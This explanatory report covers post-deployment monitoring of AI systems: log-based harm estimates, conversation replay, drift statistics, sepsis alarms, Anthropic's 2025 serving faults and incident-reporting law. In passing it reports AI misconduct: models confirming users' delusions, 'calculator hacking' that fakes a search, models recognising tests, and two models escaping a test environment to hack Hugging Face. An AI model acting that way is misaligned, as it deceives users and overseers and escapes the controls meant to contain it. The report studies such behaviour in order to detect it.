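The best-known figures from logs of use appear in OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025). The company published them as initial estimates that might change materially.

| What OpenAI looked for | Share of users active in a week | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Possible signs of a mental health emergency related to psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
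| Suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Potentially heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

For suicide, the share of users counts only explicit indicators of potential planning or intent, while the share of messages also includes implicit indicators and suicidal thoughts. The rows can't be added together, because one person can show several signs. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) reports that ChatGPT had over 800 million weekly users. At that scale, 0.15% of users is about 1.2 million people a week, and 0.07% is about 560,000.

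These are estimates of how many users may be in distress, not of how many ChatGPT has harmed. Many would have been in distress without it, and some may have got help from it. Estimating a harm rate would also require knowing how often ChatGPT responded badly in these conversations and what the consequences were. OpenAI says an update to its GPT-5 model cut the rate of responses falling short of its standards by 65% to 80%, depending on the subject, but it doesn't give the rate itself.

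OpenAI acknowledges the false-alarm problem in a footnote, using the example of a disease that affects one person in 10,000. It estimates that the same proportion of messages show signs of psychosis or mania. A classifier that wrongly flagged one harmless message in 10,000 would flag that proportion of messages even if no user were ill.

More than 170 clinicians contributed to the work, and psychiatrists and psychologists compared over 1,800 responses from different models. They agreed 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable. Two people tossing coins would agree half the time, so this is only moderate agreement. The figure measures agreement about the quality of ChatGPT's replies, not how reliably anyone can recognise psychosis from a user's messages.

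In a later Anthropic study, Sharma and colleagues used Clio to analyse 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They looked for "disempowerment potential", a conversation's potential to distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. A small model first screened out irrelevant conversations, and a larger one rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic calls it severe when the AI's influence is so extensive that it fundamentally compromises the user's own judgement.

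The most common severe problem, found in 0.076% of conversations, was potential distortion of reality, for instance when Claude confirmed a delusion. At 100 million conversations a day, that rate would mean 76,000 such conversations daily. Users showed severe vulnerability in about one conversation in 300, and The Decoder reports rates of one in 1,200 for emotional attachment and one in 2,500 for dependency. These rates can't be compared directly with OpenAI's, which are per user or per message and use different definitions.

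The screening model kept almost 90% of the conversations with moderate or severe signs, so it dropped at least a tenth of them. If it dropped severe cases of reality distortion at the same rate, their share of conversations should be about 0.084% instead of 0.076%. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but on a four-level scale a model could rate every moderate case as severe and still be within one level.

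Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message that Claude had written. They found actual distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of actions in 0.018%. They reasonably consider these figures likely lower bounds, since people who regret following advice may never return to say so. But false alarms would inflate them. If the model wrongly flagged distorted beliefs in only two conversations in 10,000, those errors would account for about 40% of the 0.048%.

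### Replaying real conversations on a new model

Logs can also help a company predict, before release, how a new model will behave. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how OpenAI does this. The company takes a random sample of recent conversations, removes identifying details, and cuts each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. AI graders count various kinds of misbehaviour in these replies, then repeat the count on real traffic after release to check the prediction.

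The researchers tested replay on about 1.3 million conversations from four versions of GPT-5. Across three releases, the rate of some kind of prohibited content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5 in 13 cases. Replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of them. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, got seven right, about as many as guessing would.

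Predicting the actual rates was harder. Forecasts were generally within a factor of two to five of the real rate. For GPT-5.4, replay was more accurate than assuming no change in 11 of 20 categories, but it was no better overall. In the 11 categories where the rate changed by a large amount, replay was more accurate in 8. The team revised its GPT-5.4 forecasts after the model's release but before looking at the results, so they were not strictly made in advance.

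Replay's largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the replay software and the real product. Without them, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5, so better engineering could fix much of the problem. Replay would also have revealed calculator hacking before the release of GPT-5.1, the first model to show it, but the researchers only established this afterwards.

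Replay reduces the problem of models recognising tests. When asked whether records came from tests or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled 5.1% of replayed conversations as tests, compared with 5.4% of real conversations and at least 99% of traditional tests.

The work of agents that edit files or send requests to other computers is harder to replay, because letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. OpenAI had another model imitate the systems' responses, using the original record, a copy of the code as it stood at the time and other aids. A model asked to tell real sessions from simulated ones was then wrong 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The error rate was 11.6% when the simulating model lacked those aids.

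Like shadow mode, replay can't show how users would have reacted to the new model. The earlier replies in each conversation also come from an older model. Anthropic uses this in a harder test of how well new models can change course, in which they continue troubled conversations that users had sent in as feedback. In conversations involving suicide, self-harm or other mental health struggles, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately 91% of the time, compared with 36% for the older Opus 4.1. The test doesn't measure how often a model will need to change course.

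Replaying old conversations can also miss rare harms. If a model fails catastrophically once in 10 million conversations, a replay of one million has about a 10% chance of including at least one failure. And a new ability may lead people to use the model in ways that no old conversation contains.

Outside researchers generally can't run the strongest version of this test because, as OpenAI acknowledges, real conversations are private and companies usually can't share them. Williams and colleagues instead tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024 whose users had agreed to publication. The average forecast from WildChat was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for forecasts from OpenAI's own recent data. The WildChat forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would do better 64% of the time. They are useful to outsiders who have no other data, but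 too inaccurate to check a company's claim about a particular harm.

### What the logs don't contain

Most of the harm that matters happens after the conversation ends. Clio analyses only conversations, so it can't show whether the man with bipolar disorder lost his savings or his sister got him to a doctor in time. Complaints may reveal some of these outcomes, but satisfied users can be at risk too. In feedback that users sent to Anthropic, conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received more thumbs-up ratings than average. Companies also monitor the reasoning that models write out before answering, which can reveal intentions that aren't apparent from the answer, but only as long as the reasoning is readable and honest.

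Some customers' conversations never reach the analysts. The published Clio results leave out business customers, including everyone who uses Claude through other companies' software. Anthropic examines some of that traffic for safety investigations, but it excludes certain accounts, such as those of trusted organisations whose contracts forbid it to retain their data. OpenAI's replay study leaves out business customers, temporary chats, conversations with attached files and users who do not let the company use their data to improve its models. A hospital has good reasons to forbid a model's developer to retain its data. If the clinic's triage assistant runs on a large company's model under such a contract, that company will learn nothing from the assistant's mistakes, and the clinic has to keep and examine the records itself.

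A developer that publishes its model's weights has no logs from copies running on other people's computers. *International AI Safety Report Second Key Update* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025) reports that modified versions of image models with published weights have become the most common tools for making AI-generated child sexual abuse material. The original developers could miss all of this material even if they monitored every image made on their own servers.

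## Detecting when performance changes after release

An accurate estimate of a system's harm rate can go out of date because of drift, a change after release in the inputs, the system or the world that alters how well the system works. The way to detect drift depends on what has changed.

Sometimes the inputs change while the right answer for any given input stays the same. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) call this covariate shift in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*. For example, a hospital might buy a new X-ray machine that produces grainier images. What counts as a tumour hasn't changed, but a program trained on the old machine's images may start to miss tumours.

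In concept drift, the relation between inputs and correct answers changes. Before 2020, fever in a hospital patient was a useful sign of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, often a bacterial one. Covid-19 then gave many patients a fever without a bacterial infection. *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence* (Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues, 2021) describes how this disrupted a sepsis alarm at the University of Michigan's hospital. The hospital switched the alarm off in April 2020.

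The system can also change, for example when a supplier replaces the language model inside a triage assistant, and the clinic may not know. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lists limited visibility into other companies' underlying models among the risks of medical devices that use generative AI (Eglovitch, 2026, *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices*). Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that evidence of reliability expires when the model, its reference documents or its tools change.

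A hospital can detect a change in inputs without knowing the right answers by comparing this month's ages, symptoms or image brightness with last year's. This comparison won't reveal concept drift if the inputs look the same, so someone also has to check outcomes. To detect a change in the system, the hospital can run the same 500 stored cases every night, several times each because the answers vary. If the pattern of answers shifts, the system must have changed, because the cases are the same.

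Dolin and colleagues propose that a hospital first test for a change in the data. If it finds one, it tests whether performance has fallen by more than a margin chosen beforehand, and then looks for the patients most affected. This avoids alarms over harmless changes. But tests for changes in data with many variables can have low power, as the paper acknowledges, and if the first test missed a change, the hospital would not go on to test performance. Where outcomes are available, monitoring performance continuously seems safer.

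### A running total of errors

One way to do this is a cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the statistician E. S. Page introduced for factory inspection in 1954. Suppose reviewers find that 2% of the triage assistant's recommendations are wrong at release, and the clinic wants to know if the rate rises to 4%. Each case gets a score, the logarithm of how much more likely its result would be at 4% than at 2%:

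- an error adds ln(0.04 / 0.02) = 0.693
- a correct case adds ln(0.96 / 0.98) = −0.0206, so it lowers the total slightly.

The clinic keeps a running total, resets it to zero whenever it would go negative, and investigates when it reaches 5. Without the reset, a good year would leave the total so far below zero that a new fault would take months to bring it back up.

At an error rate of 2%, the average change per case is 0.02 × 0.693 − 0.98 × 0.0206 = −0.0063, so the total keeps falling back to zero. At 4%, it is 0.04 × 0.693 − 0.96 × 0.0206 = +0.0079. Dividing 5 by 0.0079 gives a detection delay of roughly 630 cases. If the total starts at zero, the true average is closer to 540, because the resets cancel some of the downward steps. With fifty patients a day, the clinic would notice the change in about eleven days, after about 22 errors, half of which would have happened at the old rate.

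A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but a longer delay. The table shows approximate averages.

| Alarm threshold | Cases between false alarms, at a steady 2% | Cases until detection, after a rise to 4% |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,300 | 290 |
| 5 | 28,000 | 540 |
| 7 | 216,000 | 790 |

Raising the threshold by 2 makes false alarms seven or eight times rarer and adds only about 250 cases to the delay in detecting a real change. A clinic with fifty patients a day would get a false alarm about every nine weeks with a threshold of 3, compared with about every nineteen months with a threshold of 5. At the lower threshold, staff might soon learn to ignore the alarms.

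The chart is much slower to detect changes smaller than the one it was designed for. If the error rate rises but stays below about 2.9%, the total still tends to fall, and an alarm depends on an unlucky run of errors. An average can also hide a serious problem in a small group. Suppose the error rate jumps from 2% to 10% for one patient in twenty, perhaps those who write in a second language. The overall rate rises only to 2.4%, and the clinic's chart would take around 6,000 patients to raise an alarm. A separate chart for that group would take about 100 of its members, or about 2,000 patients overall.

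Changes in the rate of rare errors still take too long to detect. If the share of urgent patients the assistant sends home doubled from one in 5,000 to two in 5,000, a chart designed to detect that change would need data on about 55,000 urgent patients, which would take thirty years to collect at five a day.

### Staying valid under continuous checking

A CUSUM chart avoids the extra false alarms that come from repeating an ordinary significance test, but the intervals in the table assume that cases are independent. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) describes methods whose guarantees can hold without that assumption.

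The idea is easiest to understand as a bet against the claim that the error rate is at most 2%. An account starts with one dollar, doubles after every error and shrinks to 0.9796 of its value after every correct case. If the error rate is exactly 2%, the bet is fair, because

0.02 × 2 + 0.98 × 0.9796 = 1.

By a theorem called Ville's inequality, an account that starts with 1 dollar, never borrows, and makes only fair or unfavourable bets has at most a one-in-twenty chance of ever reaching 20 dollars. The clinic can therefore check the account after every patient, for as long as it likes, and raise an alarm at 20 dollars with at most a 5% chance of ever raising a false one.

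A single account is slow to detect a fault that starts late. After 10,000 cases at a 2% error rate, it would typically hold far less than a trillionth of a cent. If the rate then rose to 4%, the account would need about 8,400 more cases to reach 20 dollars. Shin and colleagues solve this by opening a new account before every case and adding up all the balances. While the error rate is 2%, the total after *n* cases averages *n* dollars. If the clinic raises an alarm when the total reaches 28,000 dollars, false alarms will therefore come at least 28,000 cases apart on average.

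This guarantee holds as long as the next patient's chance of an error, given everything that has happened so far, is never above 2%, even if cases aren't independent. A week of unusually difficult patients could break that condition, but then the assistant really would be making more errors. Detection takes somewhat longer than with a CUSUM chart designed for exactly the change that occurs.

Hospitals also need to limit false alarms across many charts. If a hospital runs twenty independent charts on the same patients, and each gives a false alarm about every 28,000 cases, the hospital will get a false alarm about every 1,400 cases. Dolin and colleagues recommend methods that limit the proportion of alarms that are false, even as results keep arriving.

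### Outcomes that come late or change

All these methods need someone to mark each case as right or wrong. Dolin and colleagues point out that the true answer is often late, expensive or missing. If the clinic waits 30 days to learn whether patients sent home were seriously ill, it will detect the doubled error rate after about 41 days instead of 11. If it can afford a doctor's review of only one case in ten, collecting 540 reviews will take more than three months.

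Performance is harder to measure when the system's advice can change the outcome. Suppose a program watches 1,000 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without treatment. It raises an alert for 80 of these and for 120 others, so 40% of its alerts are correct. Doctors give antibiotics after each alert and prevent sepsis in 40 of the 80. Hospital records then show sepsis after only 40 of 200 alerts, or 20%. The program also appears to have caught 40 of 60 cases, or 67%, when it caught 80 of 100.

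When an alert helps doctors prevent an illness, it looks like a false alarm, so the program appears to perform worse as doctors respond better. A chart of these errors might signal a problem only because nurses had started giving antibiotics sooner. If engineers retrained the program on the same records, it would learn to underestimate the danger of the warning signs. The bias can also make a program look more accurate than it is. If doctors withdraw treatment because a program predicts that a patient will die, the death makes the prediction look correct.

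A hospital could hide alerts from a random share of patients to see what happens without them, but this is hard to justify once it believes the alerts save lives. Hiding 5% of the alerts in the example would affect only about four of the patients who would develop sepsis, too few to measure much. Running the program in shadow mode before release avoids this problem, but the results become outdated. After release, the hospital can record which alerts led to treatment and ask doctors to judge whether each was reasonable given what staff knew at the time. This is slow and subjective, but it doesn't count an alert as a mistake whenever treatment prevents the illness.

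### The Epic sepsis model

Epic Systems, a large US supplier of patient-record software, developed a sepsis alarm using about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems from 2013 to 2015. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it before outsiders had published much about how well it worked. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the alarm on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays, about 7%.

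The researchers measured discrimination, which is how well a model's scores separate patients who develop an illness from those who don't. Given one random patient from each group, a perfect model always gives the patient who develops the illness a higher score, and random scoring does so half the time. Epic's model did so 63% of the time, compared with 76% to 83% in the company's own documents.

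At a threshold within Epic's recommended range, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709 of 2,552). It still raised alerts in 18% of hospital stays, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one case. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time. Alerts for these patients are the most useful, because an alert adds little when doctors are already treating the patient.

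The study doesn't show whether the model got worse or had never worked well at Michigan, because no one had independently measured its performance there at the start. A hospital that wants to detect drift needs that measurement on the first day.

Epic objected that hospitals have to tune the model before using it. Tuning the alert threshold can trade missed cases against false alarms, but it can't improve how well the model's scores separate patients with sepsis from those without, because it doesn't change the scores. In October 2022, the health news outlet STAT reported in *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* that the company had revised the model. Epic had changed its definition of when sepsis begins, made the model depend less on whether doctors had already ordered antibiotics, and begun advising hospitals to train it on their own patients' data before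 using it.

Much of the original model's apparent skill came from signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, which was a serious weakness. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) found that the model did little better than guessing on predictions made before doctors had begun to act on their suspicions.

### Where the FDA stands

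Hospitals still get little help with this kind of monitoring. Dolin and colleagues cite a review that found only 9% of AI-based health tools registered with the FDA had a plan for surveillance after release. Hospitals may still monitor some tools that lack a plan, and some plans may never be carried out. Dolin and colleagues don't cover generative models, which are harder to monitor because their outputs often have no single right answer to compare with.

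Evidence about patient outcomes is even scarcer. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, searched for trials of every AI device the FDA had cleared by 5 December 2025. Only 34 of the 1,357 were linked to a registered prospective trial, and three had been evaluated on outcomes such as death or hospital readmission. Without such results, a hospital often has no expected rate of benefit or harm to compare with later performance.

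The FDA recognises the problem but has not settled what it expects manufacturers to do. The FDA's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) asked how hospitals and companies measure AI devices in use and what should trigger a closer look. It noted that many devices are evaluated mainly on old data or fixed benchmarks, which are not designed to predict behaviour in changing conditions. The request set no policy. The agency's January 2025 draft guidance on managing AI devices throughout their life was still a draft in October 2026. According to Taylor (2026), in *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*, the FDA then made finishing it a top priority for the next twelve months, after putting it on the lower-priority list the year before.

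In August 2026, the FDA also published a discussion paper on generative AI devices. MedTech Dive reports that the agency is considering whether to accept "greater premarket uncertainty" in return for more reliance on monitoring after release. Manufacturers would be responsible for the monitoring. According to Lenz (2026), in *Regulating a Moving Target*, the paper suggests periodic benchmark tests, clinicians' review of samples, and monitoring for declining performance. Lenz, who advises device companies, notes that the FDA has suggested this sort of trade before but has been reluctant to make it, and that the monitoring may require new legal powers. Such a trade would suit devices whose errors are frequent and reversible much better than those whose errors are rare and deadly. The proposal drew more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*.

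The FDA has contracted ECRI (2026), a healthcare safety non-profit, to monitor how AI devices perform in real use. One hospital may see too few patients to detect a change that many hospitals could detect together. In *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, Yesil (2026) reports that ECRI will recruit hospitals until March 2027, analyse over 12 months of data and publish the results on public dashboards.

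ECRI's president, Marcus Schabacker, also urges hospitals to decide in advance who has the authority to take a device offline, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). He doubts that a clinician's quick glance at an AI-read X-ray offers much protection unless the hospital checks how often such glances catch serious errors.

### Anthropic's faults of August 2025

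The system itself can also get worse without anyone intending to change its behavior. In August and early September 2025, three faults in the software and servers that run Claude made some of its answers worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues*, published that September, explains in unusual detail why the company took weeks to find them.

The first fault began on 5 August, when about 0.8% of requests to the model Claude Sonnet 4 started going to servers set up for much longer conversations. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread requests across its servers sent many more requests to the wrong servers. The share peaked at 16% during one hour on 31 August. About 30% of people using Claude Code, the company's programming tool, had at least one message go to the wrong kind of server. Some users were affected much more than others because their later messages tended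 to go to the same server as the first.

Two more faults began on 25 and 26 August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into computer code. The other came from an attempted repair, in which engineers rewrote the code that chooses each next word and removed a workaround they thought was no longer necessary. The workaround had been hiding a deeper fault that could make the system discard the most likely word.

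Users began complaining in early August, before Anthropic's tests detected the problems, but the company could not at first distinguish these complaints from the normal variation in feedback. It opened an investigation in late August, as the complaints became more frequent and persistent. On 2 September, engineers withdrew the change that caused the stray characters. On 4 September, they corrected the routing, thirty days after that fault began, though the correction took longer to reach every platform. They also withdrew the word-choice change from one model that day, and from another on 12 September, after noticing user reports that fitted the same fault.

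Anthropic's evaluations missed the decline partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes, so a damaged answer could still pass a test. The company also says it relied too much on noisy evaluations. Noise can easily hide such a fault. Suppose, as an invented example, that 5% of normal answers are bad, compared with 15% of answers from the wrong servers. If the fault affects 0.8% of requests, the overall rate of bad answers rises only from 5% to 5.08%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that rise with an ordinary significance test, the company would have to grade more than a million answers from before the fault began and as many from after. Comparing the two kinds of server directly would require only about 140 answers from each.

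But engineers have to suspect the servers before they make that comparison, and the complaints gave them little useful evidence. Each fault produced different symptoms at different rates on different platforms, so the reports looked like random inconsistency. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected them to that day's routine change.

Anthropic's privacy rules limit when engineers can see users' conversations, especially ones that users have not sent in as feedback. This kept engineers from examples they needed to reproduce the faults. A company can reduce this conflict between privacy and debugging by recording technical details, such as which server and software version produced each answer, separately from what the user wrote. It could then compare servers without opening every conversation.

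Anthropic said it would continuously evaluate the quality of the systems that serve users, develop tests that better distinguish working from broken software, and build tools for investigating feedback without sacrificing privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting bad answers, because their examples had helped engineers isolate the faults.

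## Learning of harm from complaints and incident reports

In August 2025, users noticed faults in Anthropic's service before the company's tests detected them. Complaints and incident reports also cost much less than reviewing conversations. Their main weakness is that most harm probably goes unreported.

### From an injured patient to a recall

Suppose the triage assistant tells a woman having a stroke to rest at home, and she loses the use of her right arm. Her daughter complains to the clinic. Under the EU AI Act, a deployer such as the clinic that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the national market surveillance authority. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* interprets "immediately" as within 24 hours. If the provider doesn't answer within another 24 hours, the clinic takes over the provider's duties.

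Otherwise the provider reports the incident, investigates it, assesses the risk and corrects the fault. The authority then has seven days to take appropriate measures. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (Karathanasis, 2024) describes the same procedure and notes that the authority can withdraw or recall a system if nothing less would remove a serious risk.

A case can drop out at any point along this route. The shares in the table are invented.

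| Step | Why cases drop out | Share that continues | Cases left out of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the harm | A death at home looks natural | 60% | 60 |
| Someone suspects the AI | The family blames bad luck, or doesn't know that the clinic uses AI | 40% | 24 |
| That person finds a channel | The complaint form asks only about staff | 50% | 12 |
| That person reports | Reporting takes time and won't restore the patient's health, and staff fear blame | 25% | 3 |
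| The provider passes the report on | The provider decides that its product was not the cause | 67% | 2 |

Nobody knows what share of AI harms goes unreported, but drug safety gives some idea of how large it can be. Hazell and Shakir (2006), in *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, reviewed 37 studies and found that a median of 94% of adverse reactions went unreported. Doctors have had decades to get used to reporting drug reactions, so it would be surprising if a larger share of AI incidents were reported.

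The number of reports can also change when the amount of harm does not. If a newspaper story about the assistant doubles the share of families who suspect it, reports will double too. Complaints may also fall only because people have given up complaining.

### What reports can show without a denominator

A single good report can establish that a failure is possible and describe how it happened. Engineers could learn from the case in which a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a woman along the road without knowing how many miles Cruise's cars had driven. Reports are particularly useful for finding harms that nobody thought to test for.

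Drugs are again the best-studied example. Most of the main trials behind US drug approvals enrol fewer than 1,000 patients and follow them for six months or less. By the rule of three, 1,000 patients without a particular reaction are compatible with a rate of up to 3 in 1,000. Downing and colleagues (2017), in *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics Approved by the US Food and Drug Administration Between 2001 and 2010*, looked at what emerged later. They followed 222 new drugs for a median of 11.7 years and counted 123 safety events:

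- 3 withdrawals
- 61 new boxed warnings, the FDA's most serious kind
- 59 safety communications.

These safety events affected 71 of the drugs, or 32%. Surveillance after approval therefore catches many problems that trials miss, though some of the evidence came from later studies rather than individual reports. But surveillance is slow. Among the affected drugs, the median time from approval to the first safety event was 4.2 years, longer than most versions of a chatbot stay in use.

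Drug regulators use disproportionality analysis to pick out possible side effects from hundreds of thousands of reports. They compare how often a reaction appears in reports about one drug with how often it appears in reports about all others. *Use of proportional reporting ratios (PRRs) for signal generation from spontaneous adverse drug reaction reports* (Evans, Waller and Davis, 2001) illustrates this with British data on the antibiotic rifabutin and uveitis, an inflammation inside the eye.

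| | Reports of uveitis | Reports of other reactions | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rifabutin | 41 | 14 | 55 |
| All other drugs | 754 | 591,958 | 592,712 |

Uveitis makes up 41/55, or 74.5%, of the rifabutin reports, and 754/592,712, or 0.127%, of the others. The proportional reporting ratio is

(41/55) ÷ (754/592,712) ≈ 586.

Evans and colleagues suggest investigating any pair with at least three reports, a ratio of at least 2 and a chi-squared statistic (a measure of how unlikely the imbalance is to be due to chance) of at least 4. The pair of rifabutin and uveitis easily meets all three criteria, and doctors now recognise uveitis as a side effect of the drug.

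The table contains no count of patients, so the ratio of 586 does not measure how much rifabutin raises the risk of uveitis. The 41 cases could have come from 1,000 people taking the drug, a rate of 4.1%, or from 100,000, a rate of 0.041%. If doctors reported only 6% of cases, the true number would be about 680.

The ratio also depends on complaints unrelated to eyes. If another 945 people had reported that rifabutin upset their stomachs, uveitis would have made up 41 of 1,000 reports and the ratio would have fallen to about 32, even though the risk to patients' sight was the same. Publicity can raise the ratio by prompting doctors to report a reaction they have just read about. Many people taking rifabutin also had AIDS, which can lead to eye inflammation without the drug.

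A high ratio is therefore a reason to investigate. Evans and colleagues applied their criteria to 15 new drugs and found 481 signals. About 70% were known side effects, 13% probably came from the patients' underlying illness, and 17% needed further evaluation.

An AI company could use the same method without knowing how much each customer uses its product. Suppose 12 of 60 complaints about the newest version of the triage assistant mention missed chest pain, compared with 30 of 1,500 complaints about older versions. Those shares are 20% and 2%, a ratio of 10. That justifies pulling the records and testing both versions on chest-pain cases, which would show whether the new one is worse. The company can calculate this ratio only if it records which version each complaint concerns.

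### Monitoring plans under Article 72

Under EU law, providers of high-risk AI systems must do more than wait for complaints. The European Commission's *Article 72* requires each provider to run a monitoring system that actively and systematically collects and analyses performance data throughout the AI system's life. The provider must base this monitoring on a written plan, which forms part of the AI system's technical documentation. Where relevant, the provider must also analyse how the AI system interacts with others.

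The data may come from deployers or other sources, so the provider depends on organisations like the clinic, which know what happened to the patients but may have little reason to spend staff time passing it on. Police forces and other law-enforcement deployers don't have to share sensitive operational data.

The original Act required the Commission to set a template for the plan by 2 February 2026 in an implementing act, which is binding law. The July 2026 amendment replaced this with guidance, including a template, due by 2 September 2027. A provider can depart from guidance if it meets the Act's requirements another way. This flexibility suits unusual products, but it will make plans harder to compare, and an authority that finds a plan inadequate will have to argue from the Act's general wording. The new deadline comes only three months before the postponed rules for stand-alone high-risk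 systems begin to apply.

### Deadlines and causes under Article 73

The European Commission's *Article 73* sets separate deadlines for reporting serious incidents, which run from the day the provider or, where applicable, the deployer becomes aware of the incident.

| Incident | Latest report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
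| Death | 10 days |
| Any other serious incident | 15 days |

A widespread infringement is a breach of EU law that harms people's collective interests in several member states. Under the draft guidance, it counts here only if it is also a serious incident.

These deadlines are outer limits. The provider must report as soon as it establishes a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. For a death, it must report as soon as it suspects a link. It can send an incomplete report and complete it later. If the clinic learns of the stroke on 1 March, the provider has until 16 March to report it and the authority has until 23 March to act. A fault could therefore continue for 22 days after the clinic learned of the stroke, unless the provider fixed it sooner.

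The draft guidance counts a malfunction as a cause if the harm would not have happened, or probably would not have happened, without it. Indirect causes count too, such as a wrong analysis of a scan that leads a doctor to choose the wrong treatment. This test is sensible for a single dramatic failure, but it can work badly for harms that involve chance. Suppose the assistant sends home ten people having strokes, and all ten end up disabled. Prompt treatment would have prevented disability in three of them, but nobody can tell which three. Each patient would probably have been disabled anyway, so a provider that took the wording literally could report none of the ten cases.

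A provider could also try to blame the user, because the draft excludes harm caused by users' unexpected errors. The provider might claim that a nurse who accepted a bad recommendation made such an error, though the draft's own example of the misled doctor suggests otherwise. Under the draft, the part of the definition about fundamental rights covers only significant interference on a large scale. If a recruitment program rejected one applicant because of her ethnicity, that would probably not qualify, yet people outside the company can usually see only one applicant's case.

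After reporting an incident, the provider must first tell the authorities if it wants to alter the system as part of its investigation in a way that might obscure the cause. A company that wants to roll back a faulty version immediately would be wise to keep a copy of it and the logs.

The guidance is late. The Act required it by 2 August 2025. The Commission published a draft on 26 September and took comments until 7 November, according to the European Commission's *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents* (2025). In *European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*, the law firm Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from August 2026, but none seems to have appeared, and it has become much less urgent since the high-risk rules were postponed. The draft isn't binding, and parts of it are unfinished, including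 an example about medical devices that was left blank.

If a clinic's triage assistant is a medical device, the EU AI Act requires reports only for breaches of fundamental-rights duties. Deaths and injuries must be reported to the authorities under the EU's medical device laws. This avoids duplicate paperwork, but an AI authority looking for a fault common to AI systems used by hospitals, banks and employers would have to get the hospital cases from another source.

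### Developers of the most powerful models

Separate rules cover the companies that build the largest general-purpose models, and an incident has already tested these rules. In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was evaluating internally escaped their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI disclosed this itself. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the best-known US law on the subject, did not require it to tell the state.

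SB 53 applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and covers four kinds of "critical safety incident". Two involve death or bodily injury caused by tampering with a model's weights or by loss of control of a model. The third is harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law defines as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy more than $1 billion of property. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, outside an evaluation designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, even if no one is injured.

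An attack on another company's computers can fall outside all four if it injures nobody. The state said that this attack did not meet the threshold, according to *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026).

New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, sets a shorter deadline for reporting incidents than California's law. Illinois has since passed a law that also covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). In the EU, the AI Act requires providers of the riskiest general-purpose models to report serious incidents "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice sets specific deadlines, which act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists.

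| | California | New York | EU code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position in late 2026 | In force since January 2026 | Due to take effect in January 2027 | In use, with Commission enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 days for critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
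| Who receives reports | Office of Emergency Services; for imminent danger, a suitable authority such as the police | The state | The EU's AI Office |
| Follow-up | Developer may amend its report | – | Updates every 4 weeks; final report within 60 days of resolution |

California also lets members of the public report, which fills one of the gaps in reporting. But the state must review developers' reports and only "may" review the public's. From 2027 the state will publish a yearly anonymised summary, and the attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation, according to McGuireWoods (2025). Until the first summary appears, outsiders can't tell how many reports California has received, because the reports are exempt from public-records law.

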